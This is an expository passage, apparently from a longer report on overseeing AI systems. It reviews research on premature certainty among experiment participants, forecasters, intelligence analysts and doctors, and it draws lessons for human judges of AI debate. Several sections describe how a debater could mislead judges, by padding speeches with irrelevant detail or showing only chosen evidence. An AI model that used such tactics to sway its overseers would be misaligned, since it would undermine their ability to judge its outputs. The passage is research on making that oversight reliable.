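Some mistakes in reading evidence don't make people too sure. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) divided 379 people at the University of Siena into three groups. The 128 people in the first group read a mystery about a series of thefts with two suspects. Over ten rounds, they received one clue at a time and reported a credence after each. A clue pointed to the real thief 45% of the time and to the other suspect 30% of the time, so a clue that pointed to a suspect had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of that suspect's guilt. The remaining 25% of clues mentioned neither suspect. The researchers had told everyone that these clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so a rational participant would have ignored them.

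A second group did the same task with an urn, where white balls replaced the irrelevant clues. A third group read the mystery, but saw a message saying there was no new information instead of the irrelevant clues.

| After an irrelevant round | Mystery with irrelevant clues | Urn | Mystery with "no information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which people changed their credence | 76% | 64% | 62% |
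| Average distance from the right credence | 14 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| People who tended to reset to 50% | 45% | 31% | 11% |

Many participants moved back towards 50%, as though an irrelevant clue had cancelled what they already knew. Some reported exactly 50% even after being nearly sure. The third group read the same story and stayed closest to the correct credence, so the story alone does not explain the shift.

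The researchers simulated people who reset at the rates they had measured and who waited until they were at least 90% sure of one suspect. The median number of rounds needed was 41 with irrelevant clues. With "no information" messages, the median was 29, about the same as for a rational person. When the simulated people waited until they were 95% sure, irrelevant clues raised the median from 45 rounds to 78.

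A losing debater could take advantage of this by filling her speeches with colourful but irrelevant details. This would lead judges to doubt a correct answer rather than become certain of a wrong one. It would also mislead anyone relying on the movement test. When a judge falls from 90% to 50% for no reason, her movement exceeds her uncertainty reduction by 0.32, so a group of judges who did this would seem to have become certain too early and then retreated.

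Russo's participants read uninformative material as support for their favourite, while the Siena participants let it weaken theirs. The instructions may explain the difference, since everyone in Siena knew which clues were worthless, whereas Russo's brand descriptions were ambiguous. Debaters don't label their irrelevant points, so a debate judge is probably in a position closer to that of Russo's participants. But nobody in either experiment insisted that an irrelevant detail mattered, as a debater might.

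### Evidence that an advocate selects

An experimenter who knows the odds can detect overconfidence even in a judge who jumps from 50% to 96% and stops, a case the movement test misses. But in most of these tasks the evidence is drawn at random, whereas in debate and consultancy someone arguing for one side chooses it.

If a neutral experimenter draws three balls at random from one of the two urns, one 70% red and the other 30% red, and all three are red, the credence that it is the mostly red urn should be 93%. Now suppose that an advocate arguing for the mostly red urn privately draws ten balls and shows only three, all of them red. She could do this almost every time if the urn is mostly red, but also 62% of the time if it is mostly blue. If she always shows three reds when she has them, the right credence is only 62%. A judge who treats the three balls as random draws will therefore be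 31 percentage points too confident.

Repetition can also make a judge overconfident. Draws from an urn are separate pieces of evidence, but two arguments often rest on the same fact. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and a debater makes one point, with a likelihood ratio of 2, in four different ways. Her credence should rise to 67%, but if she counts the point four times, it will rise to 94%. She could make this mistake even if she passed every test with cards and urns.

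Experimenters could build both problems into an urn task and still calculate how confident the participant, or judge, should be. They would only need to add an advocate who sees the draws, chooses which ones to show the judge, and is rewarded for persuading the judge. The correct credence would depend on how advocates choose, but the experimenters could estimate that from their choices over many rounds. Adding an opposing advocate would make the task a small debate in which the experimenters know after every round how sure the judge should be.

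## Track records of forecasters

Nobody can calculate how confident a person should be that a president will lose power by next May, but researchers can wait to see whether it happens. Forecasting tournaments record the outcomes of hundreds of such questions, and participants revise their probability estimates for weeks or months as news arrives.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored a large tournament of this kind from 2011 to 2015. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses three years of forecasts from the winning research group, the Good Judgment Project. The data contain 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Questions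 stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their credences at any time. Each day's standing forecast received a Brier score.

### Good calibration, except near certainty

Moore and colleagues defined a forecaster's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely, so a forecaster who gave an event a 2% chance was 98% confident that it wouldn't happen. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and 63.3% of their predictions came true, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the gap as 3%. The gap in laboratory studies is typically about nine points, and the political experts in an earlier long-term study by Philip Tetlock were overconfident by about 12.

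The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training warned against overconfidence and encouraged people to ask how often similar events had happened before.

| Condition | Confidence | Predictions that came true | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
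| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mostly lowered confidence, while teamwork mostly raised accuracy. The benefits of an hour's training lasted the whole forecasting year.

Forecasters' error was much larger at the top of the confidence scale than these averages suggest. In 7.8% of forecasts, the forecaster claimed to be completely certain, but only 84% of those predictions came true, compared with 90% of predictions made with 95% confidence. This drop in accuracy appeared in all four conditions. Training and teamwork nearly eliminated the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but not the gap at complete certainty.

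At the high end of the confidence scale, the forecasters were no more reliable than the New York debate judges, whose verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

A wrong forecast at 100% is unusually strong evidence of premature certainty. A failed 96% forecast may just be bad luck, but no evidence can justify complete certainty in something that then doesn't happen. Apart from typing errors and credences rounded up from 99.6%, every failed forecast at 100% is a proven case of premature certainty. These failures make up 16% of 7.8%, or about 1.2% of all forecasts (roughly 6,200). The true share of premature certainty must be higher, because some of the certain forecasts that came true presumably had no better support.

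Under the Brier score, forecasters had little reason to avoid reporting 100%. Someone who always reports 100% and is right 84% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.13 if she reports 84%. Under a log score, a single wrong forecast at 100% would have given her an infinite penalty.

Moore and colleagues found that forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than those between 86% and 95%, and were especially inaccurate when made early in the period a question was open. Their charts measure time as a share of that period. Questions stayed open for between one and 549 days, so the first fifth could last a few hours or more than three months.

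IARPA had also tried to exclude questions whose answer it considered more than 90% likely, so forecasters who were certain in the first few days were certain about questions chosen for their uncertainty. Some of them may have reported more certainty than they felt. Moore and colleagues compare them to a baseball player swinging for a home run, and a leaderboard that features only the best scores encourages risky forecasts.

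More information did not generally make forecasters more overconfident. As a question's closing date approached, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the small gap between them hardly changed.

### Forecasters changed their minds too much

Augenblick and Rabin's movement test compares how far credences move with how much uncertainty falls. They applied it to forecasts from the same tournament and report, in the 2019 version of their paper, that movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20% across 3,408 forecasters and 291 events. About 64% of forecasters moved too much. Moving too much seems to be a personal habit, since people who did it in the first half of the year tended to do it in the second. Among those who forecast more often than average, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71.

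Careless reporting probably isn't the main cause of the extra movement. To produce this much, random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for credences near 50%, which the two economists consider implausible.

The surplus means forecasters moved back towards 50% more than rational people would, whereas locking in usually produces too little movement. Forecasters who locked in on wrong answers could still have inflated the 20% figure, because it includes the true outcome as each person's final credence. But when Augenblick and Rabin excluded the outcomes, the surplus rose to 32%, so locking in can't be the whole explanation.

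The 32% figure has a different weakness, because forecasters chose when to record a change. Suppose a rational forecaster at 90% has an 80% chance of soon becoming certain and a 20% chance of falling to 50%. If she logs in only after a fall, all her recorded changes will be towards 50%, and she will look erratic. Including the outcomes corrects this. Since the surplus appears with or without the outcomes, overreaction and reversal are the more likely explanation for the group as a whole, though a minority may still have settled on an answer too early.

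A modest bias is enough to produce a 20% surplus of movement. In the economists' simulations, people who overread new evidence by raising every likelihood ratio to a power of about 1.2 moved too much by roughly that amount. So did people who read new evidence correctly but slightly discounted what they already knew. Overreading is the more likely explanation for these forecasters, because they were slightly too sure, and discounting old evidence makes people less sure than they should be.

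### What small revisions reveal

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied the revision habits of 515 people who forecast alone in the same tournament. They sorted people by how often they revised their forecasts and how large their revisions were, then measured their accuracy on a separate set of questions.

| Revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
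|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

These Brier scores add the squared errors on both answers, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Discrimination measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and higher is better. It accounts for most of the 0.140 difference between the best and worst groups, while calibration accounts for only 0.021.

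The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and typically revised by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in each season, made about five forecasts per question and revised by 11 points on average.

People who made small revisions were accurate mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so their record is not a reason for judges to revise in smaller steps. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been smaller, and accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%.

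This suggests slight underreaction, which seems to contradict the movement test. Both results could come from forecasters who started out too sure. Suppose a forecaster opens at 90% when 70% is warranted, then reconsiders without any real news and drops to 75%. Her movement is 0.0225 and her uncertainty has risen by 0.0975, so she adds 0.12 to the surplus. She has moved too much by that measure, but she would have been more accurate if she had moved further, to 70%.

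The rest of the evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Atanasov and colleagues also ran the movement test, and found an average surplus of 0.074 among people who made large revisions but only 0.006 among those who made small ones. The people who made large revisions also had worse first forecasts. The explanation would also account for Moore and colleagues' finding that extreme forecasts were least accurate near the start. Premature certainty in the tournament may therefore have come mostly from opening forecasts, which later revisions only partly corrected.

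Forecasters who revised more often made more accurate final forecasts. Frequency of revision was the best predictor of final accuracy, but it was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts. Frequent revisers also read more news, so revising may not be why they were more accurate.

Repeatedly entering the same probability is a poor warning sign that a forecaster has locked in. People who did this were slightly less accurate than others with similar revision habits, but the simple correlation with accuracy was close to zero.

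These habits may not carry over to debates. World events often develop gradually, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results might not apply where a single event can change everything, as in sport. A decisive quotation can do the same in a debate, so a judge who jumps from 50% to 99% has not necessarily judged badly.

### Analysts who were not sure enough

Professional intelligence analysts have erred toward underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reports that the forecasts came from two teams in a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa.

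The little miscalibration the researchers found came mainly from underconfidence, as they explained in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. Analysts were even more underconfident on harder forecasts, although difficult questions usually make people overconfident. The researchers also showed that an agency could correct much of this afterward by mapping each stated probability to a more accurate one.

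The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found underconfidence in the 2,013 that the researchers could score. Analysts had expressed these forecasts in words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers, and some of the underconfidence may come from that translation. If an analyst who is 90% sure writes "likely" and a researcher counts it as 75%, she will look less confident than she was.

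If the underconfidence is real, the analysts' working conditions may explain it. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that analysts are constantly warned in training about overconfidence and almost never about underconfidence. Analysts who must answer for their mistakes may respond by hedging everything, which makes their reports less useful. If an organisation gave its AI overseers the same one-sided warning, they might rarely be certain too early, but their judgments would also be less informative.

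### Near-zero forecasts of AI progress

Confident doubts about AI have recently proved wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The worst errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

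Giving 7% to an event means giving 93% to it not happening, so if it happens, the log score is −3.84, the same as for any forecast that is wrong at 93% confidence. But events that deserve 7% should happen about one time in 14, so this miss alone doesn't prove that Todd was too sure. A median date of 2054 is even weaker evidence of overconfidence, because it doesn't show how much probability each researcher gave to the next two years.

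Many of the other predictions were estimates of a quantity. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Such an estimate can be badly wrong without being overconfident if the forecaster also gives a wide enough range. In two of the five formal forecasts Todd reviews, the outcome fell outside his range, and both times progress was faster than he had allowed for.

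Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, while others were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

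Even a long list of misses in one field would be weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. Todd's early forecasts were too low largely because he didn't know whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 AI milestones that all depend on whether such an acceleration continues. There is a 95% chance that none of them will arrive and a 5% chance that all 20 will. If all 20 arrive, she will look badly overconfident because of one piece of bad luck.

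People also review AI forecasts partly because AI has been surprising. A forecaster who rightly gives a 5% chance of a major surprise in each of 20 unrelated fields has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers who look only at the fields with surprises will see only her failures. IARPA's questions are a better sample in this respect, because the agency chose them before anyone knew the answers and they covered many countries and subjects.

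Repeated misses in the same direction are some evidence against a forecaster's reliability, because a forecaster should learn from the early ones. Todd says that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

A record of how people's credences changed during discussion could show whether argument moves them away from near-zero forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had a suitable design, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Comparing their forecasts at each stage with the outcomes would show whether deliberation corrected unwarranted doubts or strengthened them.

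### Why overseers may do worse

Scoring forecasts against outcomes can show that a group's 95% forecasts come true less than 95% of the time. That finding applies only to the people who made the forecasts, and tournament forecasters differ from ordinary overseers in several ways.

The forecasters were volunteers, and most spent several hours a week reading about their questions. They also chose which questions to answer, and the average person answered 65 of the 344. Anyone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in her condition, so it made sense to skip subjects she knew little about. An overseer who has to judge whatever output comes next can't protect her record in this way.

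Forecasters knew that their predictions would eventually be scored against actual outcomes, and they saw their results regularly. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that this mattered. Yet calibration was good from the start and no better among people with three years of experience, so forecasters don't seem to have learned it from feedback. Knowing they would be scored may have been enough to make them careful. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show why even people who worked alone without training did so well.

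Scores and feedback aren't enough to prevent overconfidence, since the New York judges had both and were still too sure of their most confident verdicts. Those judges also had to read arguments written to change their minds, whereas forecasters mostly read news that journalists wrote for the general public.

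## Studies of diagnostic error in medicine

A doctor usually has to act on her judgment within minutes or hours. After hearing the patient's complaint, she forms a first idea of what is wrong, then decides how much more to ask and which tests to order. Like a debate judge, she can stop whenever she thinks she knows enough. Many medical researchers consider premature closure, or stopping too soon, a leading cause of wrong diagnoses.

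### What premature closure means

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) defines premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Why Do Doctors Make Diagnosis Errors?*, published by The Doctor Weighs In, lists premature closure separately from overconfidence and from anchoring, which means relying too heavily on one piece of information, usually the first.

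Suppose a man with chest pain mentions that he spent the weekend moving furniture. His doctor anchors if she gives that detail too much weight. She is overconfident if she is 95% sure of a strained muscle when the evidence warrants 70%. She commits premature closure if she sends him home without checking his heart.

A doctor can do any of these without the others. Premature closure is an action, so it can happen without premature certainty, which is a belief. Like the New York judge who ended a debate at 70%, a doctor may stop early without being too sure, perhaps because the waiting room is full. She may also be far too sure and still check the patient's heart because the hospital requires it.

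Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* that premature closure results from the confidence doctors place in an early, misleading idea, and is not a bias in itself. If so, a doctor's early confidence would be a good warning sign of premature closure, though it would not identify doctors who stop early because they are busy.

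Some writers use the term more broadly. *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (2012) applies it to cases in which the doctor may never have thought of the correct diagnosis. As evidence, it cites a study by Schiff and colleagues of 583 errors, in which the most common failure was not considering the diagnosis or considering it late. But a doctor who has never heard of a disease won't consider it, however long she deliberates.

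### What audits of errors can show

Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine from hospital quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the medical records and, where possible, interviewed the people who had treated the patients.

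"Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine" (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors and classed seven as nobody's fault. It identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93, almost six per case. Organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause. But because a typical case had several contributing factors, avoiding premature closure would not necessarily have led to the right diagnosis.

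Audits differ on how often a lack of knowledge contributes to diagnostic errors. Graber and colleagues rarely found that doctors lacked the necessary knowledge. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* examined 181 errors from closed malpractice claims and found that gaps in knowledge contributed to 48% of them, and failures of judgment to 79%. The cases came from different places, which may explain some of the difference. But reviewers also have to decide whether a doctor who overlooked a disease knew too little about it or stopped thinking too soon, and they can seldom tell from the medical record. The reviewers of the malpractice claims also knew how each case had ended in court, and agreed only moderately about whether there had been an error.

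Even a perfect audit of errors leaves out everyone who stopped early and was right, as did the review of mistaken debates in New York, so it can't show how often early closure occurs or does harm. The example that follows uses an invented clinic with 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor settled on her first idea | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Doctor kept considering alternatives | 200 | 20 | 10% |

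Auditors reviewing the 60 errors would find early closure in two thirds of them and might well conclude that it was the leading cause, even though the doctors who closed early were wrong half as often as the others.

The full table doesn't prove that early closure was harmless either, since doctors presumably settled quickly on the easier patients. To measure the harm, we would need to know what would have happened if they had kept thinking about those 800. Perhaps they would have corrected 30 of the 40 errors but talked themselves out of 10 correct diagnoses. An auditor could find the 30 missed corrections by reading the files of patients who came to harm, but would not find the 10 errors that quick decisions prevented, because those errors never happened.

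Dhaliwal (2017), in *Premature closure? Not so fast*, cautions against applying the term too quickly. Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2014) point out that experienced doctors make many diagnoses intuitively, because most new problems closely resemble ones they have seen before, and that most of these diagnoses are correct. A doctor who recognises shingles at a glance stops considering alternatives, and her colleagues call that expertise. If reviewers call the same habit skill when it succeeds and premature closure when it fails, the term adds little information beyond whether the diagnosis was correct.

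This defence of quick judgment works best when doctors face familiar problems and learn how their cases turned out. Overseers of AI systems often have neither familiar problems nor feedback on outcomes, so their quick judgments deserve less trust than a dermatologist's.

### Experiments that include the correct diagnoses

An experimenter can avoid the missing denominator by giving every doctor the same patient and counting all the answers. Al Essa and colleagues did this with 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates, and tried to observe closure directly by timing the students' reading. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases, which appeared in three parts on successive screens. Four cases had a distracting detail near the beginning, four had one near the end and four had none. One distracting detail was that a man with cirrhosis of the liver had once had an operation for prostate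 cancer, which might tempt a student to diagnose a recurrence.

| | No distracting detail | Detail at the start | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 27% | 11% | 17% |
| Wrong diagnosis suggested by the detail | 13% | 33% | 30% |
| Reading time per word | 0.49 seconds | 0.44 seconds | 0.46 seconds |

Students read 11% faster when the detail came at the start, which saved them about 11 seconds on a 200-word case. When it came at the end, their reading time did not differ significantly from when it was left out. This fits the idea that an early suggestion makes people pay less attention to what follows. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have read selectively to confirm their first idea.

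However, closure seems to explain only a small part of the errors. A detail at the end came too late to make students skim the rest of the case, but it led nearly as many of them to the wrong diagnosis. The students were beginners who scored only 27% without any distraction, and the instructions told them to work quickly because first impressions are often correct. The researchers did not ask how confident the students were, so the study did not test their claim that confidence causes closure.

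Qualified doctors can also have trouble letting go of an early diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 44 physicians treated a simulated patient, and the researchers told 23 of them beforehand, wrongly, that the patient had a blood clot in the lung. Of the 21 who received no suggestion, 20 reached the right diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 23 who were misled. Six of the other eight kept the clot as their final answer. Doctors have some reason to trust a diagnosis they are given, because most are correct. But the findings must have pointed fairly clearly to a different diagnosis, since nearly everyone in the other group reached it. The researchers ended the trial early when the difference between the groups passed a preset limit, and trials that end this way tend to exaggerate effects.

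Keeping an early diagnosis can also be right. Eva, Link and colleagues (2010), in *Swapping Horses Midstream*, showed 256 practising physicians a video of a patient who might have coronary heart disease. The physicians gave their first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. According to ALiEM, a website for emergency doctors, the signs fitted heart disease, but the patient also had stomach and stress-related symptoms. Halfway through, 66% of the more experienced physicians and 55% of the less experienced named heart disease.

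The less experienced physicians changed their minds more often, which made them less accurate. Those who initially diagnosed heart disease, the correct diagnosis, were more likely than experienced physicians to abandon it, while both groups switched to it about equally often. A trainer trying to prevent premature closure might have praised the less experienced group's flexibility. The result comes from a single case in which the obvious diagnosis was correct, so it can't show that experienced physicians would do as well when the obvious diagnosis is wrong.

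The share of people who change their diagnosis varies too much between experiments for one figure to describe how often doctors settle on a diagnosis too early. In *Comparison of Physician Assistant and Medical Students' Clinical Reasoning Processes*, 203 of 213 students using an online patient simulator changed their diagnosis at least once. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which family doctors changed their diagnosis 48% and 17% of the time. Doctors in the first experiment received ambiguous new information that could suggest other diagnoses, while those in the second received only findings that favoured no particular diagnosis. Doctors should change their minds more often in the first situation.

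### Whether doctors know when they are right

Doctors' confidence falls too little when cases get harder. HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes an experiment in which Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests.

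These ratings are not credences, but on any reasonable reading of the scale, a fall of 0.8 points is far too small to match a drop of fifty percentage points in accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy depends on which cases were chosen. When 94% of answers to a case are wrong, the case is probably misleading as well as difficult, like the quiz questions that Gigerenzer and colleagues criticised. With only two difficult cases, the experiment can't show how overconfident doctors are with ordinary patients.

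Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, asked 52 French physicians to decide whether each of 60 patients with headaches needed urgent investigation. The confidence scale ran from a random guess, which counted as 50%, to complete certainty, so the answers can be read as credences. Average confidence was 87.5%, while average accuracy was 78.6%. Forty-six physicians were overconfident.

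A nine-point gap is about what laboratory studies typically find, and much smaller than one would expect from the results on the difficult cases. The physicians also had some sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 88% or 89% when they were right, depending on whether the case was urgent, and between 82% and 84% when they were wrong. But this difference is so small that a hospital rechecking only the decisions its doctors doubted would miss many of the errors.

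Official guidelines list warning signs that make a headache urgent, such as a sudden onset or a stiff neck. On a typical case with a single warning sign, 58% of the physicians answered correctly, compared with 88% when there were at least two. The physicians were again almost equally confident on the harder and easier cases. Mistakes on the single-sign cases are also dangerous, because a physician who overlooks the sign sends home someone who needs urgent care.

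Lakhlifi and colleagues report that physicians were no longer overconfident when asked at the end what share of the cases they had got right. The physicians reportedly underestimated their score by about ten points. But the paper also gives a median estimate of 83%, which is higher than the median score of 78%. The ten-point underestimate and the 83% estimate can't both be correct, so the finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

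*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, *BMJ Quality & Safety*, December 2025) reviewed 77 experimental studies of doctors' confidence. The 33 studies that compared confidence with accuracy frequently found a mismatch. Some groups were overconfident, and others, mostly trainees, were underconfident. More experience did not reliably improve calibration. In one study, doctors became more confident when they received extra information about the patient that had no diagnostic value.

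Only five of the 77 studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis, so medical research has nearly the same gap as research on AI oversight.

### Reading new findings in favour of the first diagnosis

A doctor can keep asking questions without being open to changing their mind. Kostopoulou, Russo, Keenan and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, using Russo's method of comparing people's ratings of evidence with those of others who favour neither option. They gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The first findings in each case favoured one diagnosis, and the next ones favoured neither.

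The physicians read the neutral findings as support for whichever diagnosis they thought more likely at the time, and the surer they were of that diagnosis, the more they distorted the findings. On a 21-point scale, physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted the findings by an average of 1.04 points, and less experienced physicians by 1.78 points.

In the last case, the neutral findings were followed by findings that supported the other diagnosis, and 56% of the physicians who had adopted the first diagnosis kept it. This figure is weak evidence of harm. The researchers had steered half of the physicians towards each diagnosis, and by the end both groups had seen the same findings in different orders. If order made no difference and nobody ended up undecided, the share who kept their first diagnosis would average 50% across the two groups. An excess of six points among about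 100 physicians could easily be chance. The better evidence of harm is that physicians who had distorted more were also more likely to keep their first diagnosis.

In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo, 2016), 148 family doctors each read about a patient who had either a common, harmless condition or a rare, serious one. They picked one of the two, then chose which findings to look up and how many. Doctors who first chose the harmless condition usually kept it, and how they rated the findings statistically accounted for the whole link between their first and final choices. They looked up about as many findings as the doctors who decided on the serious condition, so counting the findings would not have revealed the bias.

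The analysis can't show that distortion caused the final choice, because the doctors picked their own first diagnosis. A doctor who believes for good reason that a symptom is harmless will choose the harmless condition and also rate later findings as fitting it.

In the second experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues, 248 family doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then request up to seven more findings. For each extra point of initial certainty, doctors requested 8% fewer findings, had 32% lower odds of changing their diagnosis, and rated the findings as supporting it half a point more strongly.

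We would expect the first two results from rational doctors whose certainty was warranted. The third is harder to justify, because the researchers had chosen findings meant to favour no particular diagnosis. But those findings included a normal heart tracing and the absence of blood in the stool, which are at least weak evidence against heart disease and bowel cancer. That may partly explain why doctors who had diagnosed something harmless became 1.2 points more certain after seeing such findings, while those who had diagnosed something serious became 0.4 points less certain.

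Eva and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between a doctor's initial certainty and whether she later changed her mind. They counted only changes in the most likely diagnosis, whereas Kourtidis and colleagues also counted adding or dropping a possibility. An unsure doctor who lists several possibilities has more opportunities to add or drop one. Initial certainty may therefore be a better predictor of how much a doctor adjusts her list than of whether she abandons her leading diagnosis.

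### Unsure of the diagnosis, sure of the next step

A doctor often needs to know only what to do next, and she can be certain of that while doubting the diagnosis. If missing a heart attack is 20 times as bad as sending a healthy patient to hospital, she should send anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above about 5%. If she puts a patient's chance at 30%, she should be certain that the patient needs to go, even though she has no firm diagnosis.

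Sloane, Matin and colleagues (2026), in *My confidence in the diagnosis is low*, interviewed 20 physicians from 16 hospitals, each about one case in which they had felt very confident of the diagnosis and one in which they had not. The physicians rated their confidence in the diagnosis and in their approach to the case separately. They could be very confident of their approach while unsure of the diagnosis, and said that confidence in their approach made the uncertainty easier to bear. The physicians chose their own cases and described them from memory, so the interviews show that they distinguish the two kinds of confidence but do not establish that either was justified.

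Nurek and colleagues gave doctors cases in which a serious condition could not be ruled out and the patient needed to see a specialist. Only 3% of the doctors who settled on the serious condition failed to refer the patient, compared with 70% of those who settled on a harmless one. The doctors apparently acted on the diagnosis they thought more likely and gave too little weight to the chance that it was wrong.

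An overseer who reviews suspicious activity by an AI system faces a similar choice. She may think it 30% likely that the system is misbehaving and be 99% sure that someone should pause it. If the only question on the form is "How confident are you?", two overseers who share these views may enter different numbers, one 30% and the other 99%. A researcher who read the 99% as the probability of misbehavior would wrongly record a case of premature certainty.

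### Whether AI advice makes doctors settle sooner

AI advice could make early closure more or less common. A list of possible diagnoses might remind a doctor of one she had forgotten, while a single confident suggestion might have the same effect as the wrong diagnosis in the simulator trial. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether doctors make up their minds earlier with AI advice, but several provide indirect evidence.

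Kourtidis and colleagues found that showing doctors a computer's list of possible diagnoses had no consistent effect on how certain they were of their first idea, though the researchers had expected it to make them less certain. In the second experiment, doctors who had seen the list rated later findings as slightly more supportive of their original diagnosis. The researchers suspect that many doctors found their own diagnosis on the list and took this as confirmation. A modern language model will often name the doctor's first idea too, since that idea is usually sensible.

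In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from March 2026, the confidence of students with a language model rose from 5.2 to 7 out of 10. Their five best guesses included the right diagnosis 91% of the time, compared with 47% for students without the model, so the extra confidence may well have been justified. They spent 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 for the others. The longer time seems to count against early closure, though some of it went on typing questions and reading replies. Half of the students with the model asked it no follow-up questions and may have accepted its first reply as soon as they saw it.

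Wrong advice can badly mislead a doctor who has not yet formed her own view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The review reports that when the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. After the first ten, a radiologist who is right about 80% of the time has some reason to defer to the system. The experiment therefore measures how strongly radiologists trusted the system, and only some of that trust was a mistake.

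Advice that comes after the doctor's own judgment seems to have much less influence. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers first interpreted an image and then saw feedback from an AI system. In 179 of 216 responses they said they would keep their original decision, and in only two did they say they would change it. Many may have had no reason to change, because the system agreed with them. The two experiments also differed in their images, their participants and how often the advice was wrong, so comparing them can't show how much the order matters.

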